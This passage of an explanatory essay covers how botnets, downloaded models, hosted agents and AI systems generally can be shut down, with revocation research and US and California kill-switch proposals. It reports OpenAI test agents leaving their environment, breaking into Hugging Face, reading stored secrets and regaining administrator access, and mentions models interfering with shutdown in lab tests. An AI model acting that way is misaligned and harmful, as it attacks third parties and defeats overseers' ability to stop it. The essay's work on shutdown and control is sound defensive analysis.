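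Mozi's activity then collapsed, in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. *Who killed Mozi?*, by researchers at the security company ESET, reports that they found the cause on 27 September. Somebody had sent a control message eight times, each time telling the infected devices to download and install an update. The update stopped and replaced the original malware, disabled some remote-login services and blocked several network ports. The sender had signed the message with the correct private key, which suggests that the sender was one of Mozi's creators or had their help. ESET suspects either the creators or Chinese police who forced the creators to cooperate.

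The peer-to-peer network carried only the short control message, while the update came from an ordinary rented web server. Anyone who wanted to save the botnet could have tried to block that server.

The shutdown left a small fraction of the infected devices still working as bots, according to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*. On the others, the replacement program kept the same foothold that Mozi had, and outsiders can't tell whether its sender could use it again. Nobody asked the owners for permission, and some may have lost remote access to their devices.

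### Is the key more important than the network?

Hajime, a botnet that appeared in 2016, also uses BitTorrent's directory and accepts only instructions that its author has signed. By 2017 it had infected roughly 300,000 devices. It blocked ports that Mirai used to get in, and its author claimed to be securing the devices. Researchers found no attack code, but the author could have added some at any time. Nobody else is publicly known to have obtained the signing key, and Hajime was never shut down as Mozi was.

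Comparing the two botnets suggests that having the signing key matters more than whether a network has a central server. But two cases are not much evidence, and the sender of Mozi's shutdown message is unknown. If the police got the key from people they had arrested, the shutdown depended as much on the arrests as on the key.

There are also clear exceptions. GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet of ordinary computers, required signatures on commands but not on the lists of neighbours that its members exchanged. In 2014 the FBI and its partners used this weakness to redirect infected computers to machines they controlled, without the botnet's key. When a botnet has a central server, the police can often disrupt it by seizing that server.

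Some newer botnets fall between these designs. Kimwolf, the botnet of hacked television boxes, had lost several control domains by December 2025. Its operators then put the address of their control server in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database with copies on thousands of computers. Only someone with the right private key can change the record, and no hosting company can delete it.

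However, the control server is still an ordinary computer that its hosting company can switch off. The blockchain record is also public, so investigators can read each new address as soon as the hacked devices can, and internet providers could block it automatically. Providers could also block the services the devices use to read the blockchain, but legitimate programs use these too.

The signing key is most important when there is no server to seize and the devices check signatures on everything they exchange. It helps only if their software can obey a stop order or install an update. A manufacturer of a peer-to-peer product should build in support for a stop order from the start and sign the neighbour lists as well. Each device should store the latest order and offer it to every neighbour it meets, so that a device that has been off for a month receives the order when it reconnects.

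### AI models that anyone can download

A downloaded AI model usually has no stop order. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can take the weights down or withdraw legal permission to use them, but existing copies keep working.

| What someone can still do | Who can do it | What it affects | What gets past it |
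|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the download | The website that hosts it | New users | Existing copies and file-sharing |
| Refuse to rent out computers | Cloud companies | Models that run on rented chips | Privately owned chips, or a less careful company |
| Withhold chip licences | Whoever issues them | Chips that need a licence | All other chips |
| Close accounts | Banks, email providers and software companies | What an AI agent can do through those accounts | New or stolen accounts |
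| Block an internet address | Internet providers | A machine that someone has identified | A new address |
| Seize a machine or cut its power | The police, or the building's owner | One known copy | Copies elsewhere |

These measures work better against large models. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB of memory. That would take at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 GB each. Few people have that many at home, so cloud companies could do quite a lot to stop such a model. A model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each needs only 4 GB and can run on an ordinary laptop, so cloud companies could do almost nothing to stop it.

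People can also combine their computers to run a model too big for any one computer. Petals, a system from 2022, splits a model into groups of layers and runs each group on a different volunteer's machine. The machines pass intermediate results to one another over the internet.

This makes the system easier to stop than a botnet in one respect, because the model needs all its parts. Suppose it has eight parts, each on three volunteers' machines. Shutting down the three machines that hold one part stops the whole model, even though the other 21 are still running. If each of the 24 machines instead had a 50% chance of going offline, a part would survive with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 7/8. All eight would survive with probability

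(7/8)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.34,

so the model would stop about two times in three. With open weights, however, another volunteer can download the missing part and take over, so the interruption may be short.

Some shared projects still have a coordinator. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers that contributors provided on three continents. A company in that position could presumably stop the training by ceasing to coordinate it, but it couldn't recall the weights once it had published them.

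### Shutting down the internet

The most extreme proposals concern a rogue AI system that has spread to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, examines three options that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, or using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. According to a summary of the study in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these would be reliable, and they could cause catastrophic damage or even nuclear retaliation.

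The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks and has no main switch. The networks use "gateway protocols" to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and interfering with these protocols is one way to disconnect them. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that Vermeer considers this option, but that the number of cables and spare routes could make a full disconnection practically impossible.

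Withdrawing network routes can take a single company offline. In October 2021 a maintenance error cut off Facebook's data centres, and its systems then withdrew the routes that other networks needed to find it. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. The failure also disabled tools that Facebook's engineers would have used to repair it. A global shutdown would require thousands of network operators in rival countries to act together, while cutting off most of the ways they could coordinate.

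Deep News reports that the economic consequences would be devastating. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that stopped a fifth of that would cost $60 billion a day. The one-fifth is only an assumption, and the estimate excludes deaths from disrupted hospitals and emergency services.

Even a complete shutdown might not stop the AI system. Copies inside a disconnected data centre could keep running and spread again once the connection was restored. To prevent this, investigators would have to find and remove these copies before the connection was restored, without using the internet.

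If chips needed licences that expire, a long enough internet shutdown would stop the chips running the copies, along with most other licensed chips. Leaving the internet on and refusing licences only to suspected data centres would do much less harm, but this requires knowing which data centres are involved and using chips that nobody has yet deployed at scale.

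## Shutting down a hosted AI system and its agents

A hosted AI system runs on its operator's computers, and people use it over a network. The operator can therefore switch off the model, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. AI agents are harder to stop because they act through tools, accounts and other software, some of which belong to other companies.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a hosted agent to buy spare parts. The agent checks the stockroom database, emails suppliers and logs in to their websites. It has also set up a small program on a rented server that reorders bolts every night. One morning the manufacturer finds that the agent has been ordering things nobody needs. A complete shutdown has six layers, in this order:

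| What to cut | How | What still works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New requests | The AI operator refuses them | Jobs that have already started |
| 2. Running jobs | The operator cancels them and ends their processes | Accounts that can start new jobs later |
| 3. User accounts | The operator suspends them, ends their sessions and cancels their API keys (passwords for programs) | Actions that a tool has already begun |
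| 4. Access to tools | Whoever runs each tool blocks the agent | Passwords and tokens the agent holds elsewhere |
| 5. Credentials at other companies | Each company cancels its own | Programs that no longer need those credentials |
| 6. Programs left running elsewhere | Someone finds them and deletes them | Whatever they have already done |

The operator should refuse new requests before cancelling jobs, because otherwise users or other agents could replace the jobs as fast as the operator cancels them. But if an agent is attacking somebody, the operator should block its tools at the same time as carrying out the other shutdown steps.

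Stopping the model does not stop the nightly bolt order, because the program that places it is an ordinary script that never contacts the model. The script contains a supplier's password, which anyone with a copy can keep using, and the supplier can't tell that the agent is gone.

### Actions that finish after the stop

An agent's last action may continue after the operator sees a message that the agent has stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which someone interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect.

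In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found similar faults in six frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. In five of them, while an agent paused for a person to approve one action, another action from the same step could go ahead, so a rejection might come too late. Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout. In 1,200 runs with real AI models, an action went ahead during an approval pause 215 times, or 18%. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because on more realistic customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear.

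The common agent protocols don't guarantee that an operator can stop everything. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, which agents use to communicate with one another, lets an operator cancel one task but has no command to cancel all of them. With MCP, which connects agents to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation. This is reasonable because a remote service may already have passed the point where it can safely stop, such as halfway through a bank transfer.

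Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the agent's software. Once someone cancels a job, the gate blocks anything the job sends later. It blocked all the faults he had measured and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route. In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so enforcement should not depend on the model's cooperation.

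Even a good gate can miss work that another company accepted before the stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where the controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited, but another program can still act on a message already waiting in a remote queue. They propose that an operator declare a shutdown complete only after accounting for every queue, scheduled job, reservation and credential on a list drawn up beforehand. If one service can't report on its part, the result is "indeterminate". The method doesn't cover programs that nobody knew to list.

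### Cancelling delegated permission

Agents usually get their authority from a person. The manufacturer's purchasing manager might give the agent a token, a signed file that lets it spend up to £5,000 with one supplier until Friday. The agent could then give a sub-agent a narrower token that only lets it request quotes until noon. The second token refers to the first, so if the manager cancels the first, a supplier that checks the whole chain will reject both, even if the manager doesn't know the sub-agent exists.

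*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways for the supplier to learn about a cancellation. Tokens can be set to expire after about five minutes, so that agents have to keep renewing them, or the supplier can check every link in the chain before each action. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of four links adds 200 milliseconds to every action.

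Some services check only a token's signature, which they can do without contacting another server. *FirecREST v2* (2025), which describes software for using supercomputers over the web, explains that this is faster but makes it impossible to revoke a token after issuing it. The software relies on very short token lifetimes instead.

Five minutes is still a long time for an agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the possible damage grows with the agent's speed as well as the token's lifetime. At ten actions per second, a five-minute token allows

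10 × 300 = 3,000 actions

after the manager has cancelled it. A token that is good for 50 actions allows at most 50, however fast the agent works. Petrie's proposed chips count operations for much the same reason. But a slow agent could hold such a token for weeks, so it would be sensible to limit both time and actions.

A dead-man's switch can also shut down an agent's sub-agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design in which each parent agent has to keep proving that it is still running. When the proofs stop, its sub-agents' credentials soon lapse. The operator doesn't have to find each sub-agent, but a crash in the parent also stops all the work below it.

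Revoking an agent and everything under it can disrupt departments that weren't the target. Suppose the purchasing and legal departments share a translation agent. If the manufacturer revokes the purchasing agent and everything under it, the legal department loses the translation agent too. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the agents that have no other valid source of authority. Zhu and Wang add that the translation agent must drop any unfinished work it took on for purchasing, or formally redo its authorisation through the legal department.

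### Did the revocation arrive?

Existing standards allow for some delay in revoking access. Under OAuth, which websites commonly use to let one program act on a person's account, some servers may learn of a revocation later than others. A draft called Global Token Revocation distinguishes accepting a revocation request from completing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how large that gap can be.

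Researchers set up eight gateways, servers that check an agent's permission before letting it change files or a database. Two receivers collected revocation messages, and each passed them on to four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 attempted actions then took effect, and 30 more rounds on a second set of machines gave the same result. When the path was open, no actions took effect.

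The 50% figure follows from the experiment's set-up, in which the four cut-off gateways handled 112 of the 225 actions, so it doesn't estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment also didn't measure how long an ordinary revocation takes. The practical lesson is that an operator should wait for each gateway to confirm the revocation and then check that the files and database have stopped changing. If a gateway doesn't respond, the only firm limit on further actions is the token's expiry.

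The manufacturer could avoid part of this problem by never giving the agent reusable passwords. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, checks each request and carries it out. The operator can then cut off the agent at the intermediary without contacting every supplier. The intermediary holds everybody's passwords, so it needs the same protection as any other keyholder.

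### A kill switch in the contract

Cancelling a token leaves open who has to pay for the bolts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, propose a system that would end an agent's legal authority and its technical access together. They call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA:

1. A company registers its agent under the name of a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. Machine-readable contracts state what the agent may do.
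2. A checkpoint called a legal interlock compares each action with those contracts before the action goes ahead.
3. If the agent breaks a term, copies itself without permission or loses its owner's approval, the company's control system revokes its authority and notifies the interlock.
4. Every credential derived from the agent becomes invalid, including those of its sub-agents.
5. The system sends the revocation to the other companies' interlocks. A company that hasn't received it stops trusting the credential when it expires.

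The system records when the agent's authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, so the responsible company can measure the gap between them.

That gap can be expensive for the manufacturer. Under common law, if the manufacturer has presented the agent as authorised, a supplier who accepts an order from it in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation can still hold the manufacturer to that order. AULA contracts could treat a recorded revocation as notice to the supplier. The law would have to change before the record counted as notice to companies outside the contract.

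Contracts may also include a notice period or time to fix a breach, which AULA would enforce before revocation takes effect. This delay is reasonable in a dispute over late deliveries but far too long when an agent is breaking into somebody's network, so emergencies would need a separate trigger with no delay.

AULA mainly makes other participants refuse to deal with the agent. It doesn't necessarily stop the agent from running, and it has no effect on companies that don't check. An unregistered copy would have no valid credential of its own, but it could still use a stolen password at an ordinary website. Blycha and colleagues haven't yet published detailed technical specifications for the protocols, and they list testing among the remaining work.

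### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
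| 5 July | After an internal server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents were on the internet just after midnight |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
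| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights |
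| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more saved version of a model from the family in use, and shut it down |

The slowest step was deciding to stop. OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to the tests two weeks before the attack began. Stopping that one run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the July agents used a different flaw and ran in later tests. But OpenAI could have responded to the alert by halting all such tests until someone understood what the agents were doing. The incident response leaders didn't learn until later how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

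Detection during the attack was also poor. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI had not used the automatic review system from its public products during the tests. When it later ran that system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

After the alert on 19 July, it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An operator should therefore keep shutdown controls and their credentials where agents can't reach them from their environment.

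Verification was the slowest step after the stop began. Responders needed ten days to find the last active version of the model. The report is unclear about what was still running between 23 July, when staff reported the shutdown, and 25 July, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. A complete list of saved versions and the machines running them would have made verification much faster.

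The outer layers of the shutdown also caused trouble. Some agents had created access tokens that lasted a year, and others had stored files in an account at an outside company. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents based on a different model found signing-key material those agents had left behind in the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to an internal server.

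However, deleting all these leftovers immediately would have destroyed useful evidence. Responders preserved the files from the outside account and found Hugging Face credentials among them, which helped them connect the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It is best to block access to such files, then copy them, then delete them.

OpenAI could not have revoked the credentials through a chain of delegated permission, because it had never issued them. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that credentials exposed on public websites stayed there for 12 months on average. An operator who finds stolen credentials should immediately warn the company that issued them, since only that company can cancel them.

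These dates come mostly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis doesn't cover the decision of 27 June or the shutdown.

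OpenAI plans to define which warning signs require escalation and who may pause or end a test. These changes are sensible, but they depend on the person on call being willing to interrupt a colleague's work on incomplete evidence. A default would help. For example, a test could stop automatically if an agent contacts a forbidden network, and restart only when someone approves it.

### When customers lose a model

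OpenAI could stop its tests without affecting customers, but a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), and left no time for a gradual withdrawal. Fable 5, the more widely available of the two models, returned on 1 July.

The models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built much around them. *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably refers to people who could have used it, whether or not they did. The same order would have done much more damage if companies had relied on the models for a year.

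Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to draft 600 letters a day. A doctor takes two minutes to check a draft, or eight minutes to write a letter from scratch. Without the model, the extra work comes to

600 × 6 minutes = 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours a day,

which is eight people's full shifts. The hospital could let routine letters wait for a few days, but not for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. If the model also decides which scans a doctor sees first, the hospital needs a manual way to find urgent cases within minutes. An electricity company that uses a model to sort fault reports could fall back on a simple rule, such as dealing first with the streets that generate the most calls. A pump or a circuit breaker should have a local controller that keeps it safe without any hosted model, much like the safe-mode program in a lift.

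The easiest substitute for a suspended model is often an earlier one from the same company. Anthropic's other models kept working while Claude Fable 5 was suspended. Fable 5 returned with a new filter for the hacking technique that had prompted the order. The filter blocks suspicious requests and sends them to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic claims that the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of test cases. If so, it is far less restrictive than removing the whole model, and most customers would hardly notice it.

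Anthropic also argued that several rival models, including GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the shutdown did little to keep the technique from attackers. Before ordering a shutdown, officials should check whether the same capability is available elsewhere, because the shutdown disrupts customers just as much if it is.

Customers who plan to fall back on an older model should test it on their own work beforehand, because it may fail at long tasks or return answers in a different format. If thousands of customers switch at once, the older model may also lack computing capacity until the operator reassigns machines from the suspended model. An order that covers the whole company would shut down both models, so the most important services need a substitute from another provider or a way to work by hand.

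The same preparation helps with ordinary faults. Banerjee reported in *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?* that a billing error in July made Fable 5 require usage credits and disappear from some menus. At the peak, more than 400 people complained to an outage-tracking site, and Anthropic soon applied a fix.

Many companies may not know what they would lose in a shutdown, because a model can be hidden inside software they bought. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, recommends listing the business processes that use AI, along with the provider, data and systems behind each one. Companies need the same list to stop their own agents. ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products,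 so it benefits from an alarming result, but even half that figure would leave many companies without a tested way to stop an agent.

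## Writing the legal power to order a shutdown

When the US government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had no law written for shutting down AI, so the Commerce Department used export controls. These mostly limit what companies send abroad, but US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. This is probably why the order covered only foreign nationals.

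Anthropic said the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The method let people use the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Americans also lost access to both models because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

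The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for when, or by what standard, to use it (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). A company has few ways to fight such an order, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers.

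Commerce had also ordered a cut that Anthropic had no way to make. A law that lets officials order narrow measures has to require companies to build the ability to carry them out beforehand.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The table shows how the bill deals with eight issues that any shutdown law has to settle.

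| What a law must settle | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Target | AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, offered by companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
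| Measures | Anything proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown |
| Speed | The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied |
| Appeal | To the department within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Liability | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but no rule on customers' losses |
| End date | None |

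Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

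Only the second of these requires any damage. Read literally, the fourth could cover an AI purchasing agent that orders thousands of unneeded bolts, if the agent runs on a large enough model. The main protection against overreaction is the rule that orders must be proportionate.

The trigger is narrow in one respect, because the incident must already have occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but that phrase appears only in a passage on the measures companies may have to build, not in the emergency power. If criminals were about to use a model to attack a power grid, and the model was doing what they asked, the department would probably have to wait until the attack had caused damage before it could act.

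A bigger problem is that the revenue test may leave out new models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if the $500 million has to come from that model, the company isn't covered for it until January 2027 at the earliest, and by then it may have released a successor. The problem disappears if revenue from the company's AI systems in general counts. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, but settling it in the bill's text would be safer.

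The $100 million test would also weaken as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices fell by 20% a year, $100 million would buy about three times as much computing after five years (1 ÷ 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3.05). A developer could then train a model three times as large without reaching the threshold, unless the department lowered it.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The sponsors also promise a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down, but the text only requires the department to *consider* making companies build the milder tools, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Disabling one capability is close to what Anthropic eventually did with its filter for Fable 5, and it would be a pity if that tool were optional.

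### A week without an answer

Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask it to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't answer, the petition fails. A company with an excellent case could therefore spend

48 hours + 5 days = 7 days

offline before it gets a reply, and the reply might be silence. It could go to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sooner and ask the judges to suspend the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline. It also gives these rights of appeal only to the company. A hospital that relied on the model would have no say.

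The bill's worst omission is that it sets no end date for shutdown orders. Officials who have ordered a shutdown have little reason to lift it, since they would get the blame if something went wrong afterwards. An emergency order could instead lapse after seven days unless the department renewed it with fresh evidence that the system should stay off.

A $20 million fine is nearly 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. The larger company might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The department can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which would probably worry it more.

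Under the bill, a company isn't penalized for any technical defect it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form, but a shutdown switch that fails in an emergency might also count as a technical defect. The company could apparently repair it three weeks later and pay nothing. The bill would be better if it excluded failures during a real emergency.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

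In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the Anthropic order. On a plain reading, the bill would probably have given the department no power in either case.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out two gaps in the bill's coverage of the Hugging Face breach. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during OpenAI's own test of hacking ability. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. That model would also fail the revenue test because it had no customers.

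A government lawyer could still argue that the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had already left theirs. The lawyer could also cite Roll Call's report that the agents used a GPT model together with the unreleased one. But OpenAI would have had a good answer, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment.

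Even with better wording, an order would have come too late to prevent the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The bill's reporting deadline wouldn't have helped either, because companies get 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A report on what OpenAI discovered on 20 July would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the models.

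The audit might have been more useful. After a company confirms that it has obeyed an order, the department has to verify this through inspections or technical records. An inspector might have found the saved version that OpenAI's staff missed for six days, though perhaps not if the company's records were incomplete.

Two changes would close most of the gap. The exemption for tests could end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment, and the bill could cover models that a large developer uses only internally.

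The Anthropic case falls outside the bill for other reasons. Researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards isn't one of the four kinds of incident, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it had earned nothing in the previous year. People who think the June order was an overreaction may be glad of this, but the bill doesn't stop the government from using export controls again in a similar case.

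The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he may have a better chance next year because Democrats won majorities in both chambers.

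### Other proposals

None of the powers in this table exists yet.

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | When | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company that developed it | If it became uncontrollable | A senator blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody new, since the bill is about standards | Not applicable | Introduced on 15 September |
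| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Need a new state law |

The Senate bill, sponsored by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This avoids giving the government a new power. But in the Hugging Face case, the company could already stop its tests and was slow to do it, which means that requiring a switch would have changed little.

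Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's worry is reasonable for a bill with vague limits. Lieu's financial tests would exclude most prescription software, although a small program built on a large company's model would still stop working if that model went offline. On 24 September, Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's, ITPro reports.

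The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the standards agency NIST to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the guidelines would tell organisations how to keep track of agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The Act wouldn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown, but organisations need to know which agents they have before they can stop them.

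The FRONTIER Act would do more than Lieu's bill about cases like Hugging Face, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the *development* of AI, which could include a model still in testing. A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the bill might become part of a larger package with a vote in December.

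A proposed UK amendment concerns shutting down data centres rather than individual models. Switching off a data centre stops the models running there even if the AI company refuses to help or has lost control of its software. But the same data centre may also host a bank's systems, a hospital's records and hundreds of small websites, and a copy of the model in another country would be unaffected. Shutting down a data centre therefore makes sense as a last resort, after the company has failed to stop the model.

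### California's order and what followed it

California began debating kill switches before Congress did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build one. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise that requires openness but gives the state no regulatory control.

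SB 53, which is in force, doesn't let the state order a developer to stop anything. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Newsom reconsidered the kill switch after the summer's incidents. On 18 September 2026 he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order only tells state agencies to study several changes to the law and report back by 16 November, although some headlines made it sound like a kill-switch mandate. One of these changes is a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works.

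The governor released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state proposes that companies prepare verified plans for shutting down their models and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* relays more details from the Anadolu news agency:

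- an order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it;
- officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat;
- they would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed;
- the state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

This design is better than the federal bill's because officials could act before the harm occurred, they would need compelling evidence, and the order would have to end "once the danger has passed." That phrase is still rather vague, because officials could disagree for months about whether a model is safe. A fixed expiry date would be harder to ignore.

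The shutdown power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. An emergency power is of little use if officials don't learn of incidents promptly.

State legislators can propose bills from 7 December, but Congress could override any that pass. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but as of 26 November she had not published the text. Neither version clearly settles whether a state could order a shutdown, or what a company should do if California told it to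 switch off a model that the federal government wanted kept running.

### Powers already in law

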